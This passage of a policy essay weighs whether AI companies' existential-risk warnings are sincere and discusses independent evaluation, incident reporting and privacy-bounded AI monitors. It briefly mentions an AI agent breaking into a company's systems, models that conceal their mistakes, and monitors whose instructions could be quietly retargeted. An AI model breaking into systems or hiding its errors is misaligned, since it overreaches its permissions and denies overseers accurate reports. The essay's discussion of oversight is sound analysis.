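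AI developers don't always gain from voicing these fears. Fear of mass unemployment can lead to taxes on AI companies and to hostile customers. Some safety rules also burden the leading companies more than newcomers. California's falls mostly on the largest developers, so Anthropic's support for it is hard to explain as an attempt to crush small rivals. Support for a ban on open-weight models would be much easier to explain that way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that companies talk a good deal about present harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if they wanted talk of extinction to distract from those harms.

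Some of what the companies have done also cost them money. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused part of its training, each for a matter of weeks, and Anthropic's S-1 contains warnings that could put off investors. The costs were modest, and the Mythos announcement brought a lot of publicity. These decisions show that the companies will accept a short delay for safety, but we can't tell from them what either would do if caution meant falling a year behind.

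Some warnings also predate the companies they might promote. ABC News notes that in September 2026 Musk referred to his 2014 post suggesting that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He wrote it before he helped found OpenAI and long before he founded xAI. Altman also wrote about the danger of superhuman AI in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. It is therefore unlikely that they invented the fear to sell a product, though they could still be using it selectively now.

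Better evidence would come from cases where sincerity and self-interest lead to different behaviour:

- A sincere company asks legislators in private for what it supports in public. Anthropic did poorly here in October, when its leaked draft bill proved narrower than Amodei's June proposal.
- Its internal messages show executives discussing the danger before they discuss how an announcement will look. Courts can obtain such messages, and evaluators working inside a company might see some of them.
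- It supports limits that would cost it more than its rivals, and keeps supporting them after it loses the lead. A company that only wants to protect its position would be keenest on a freeze while it is ahead.
- It changes its forecasts when the evidence changes, including when the change is bad for business. The softer statements on jobs in May 2026 don't settle much, because they fitted both the employment data and the planned share sales.

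Developers' motives matter less when outsiders can check the danger. METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face break-in, so the public doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's account or Amodei's interpretation of it.

### Measures that help with both

Independent evaluation is also useful against slow harms, as long as it continues after release. Strauss and colleagues propose that developers give outsiders structured access to records of how people use their models. Approved academics would see limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Researchers could search the same records for new ways around a model's safeguards and for signs that a chatbot encourages addictive use. The records wouldn't show jobs that employers never advertised, so governments would still need data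 from employers.

Incident reporting has similar advantages. Doctors can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor include adverse event reporting for AI, along with whistleblower protection, among the policies that should help however AI develops. A clinician could report a patient who seems dangerously attached to a chatbot, and a company could report an agent that broke into its systems. One report about attachment would prove little, but 200 after the same chatbot update would justify an investigation. Current state laws would not cover most of these cases.

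Stronger public institutions would make both kinds of information more useful. A labour agency has to notice when beginners aren't finding work, and a public health laboratory has to notice an unusual infection. Both need staff who understand what current models can do. The two would compete for money, but neither would make the other's job harder. Barak adds that a fair distribution of AI's economic gains would make a "hot mess" less likely. He also wants more research on making models trustworthy, partly because courts and auditors can't safely use a model that conceals its mistakes.

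The two fears still conflict over privacy. To catch someone planning an attack, a developer has to look at what customers are doing, but privacy is one of the best protections against an oppressive government. Barak suggests letting AI monitors read the data under strict rules about what they may report, with time limits on storage and no human access. That could protect customers better than having employees read their conversations. But whoever writes the rules could change them so that a system that looks for pathogen recipes looks for political dissidents instead. Outside evaluators would therefore need to be able to inspect the monitors' instructions as well as the models.
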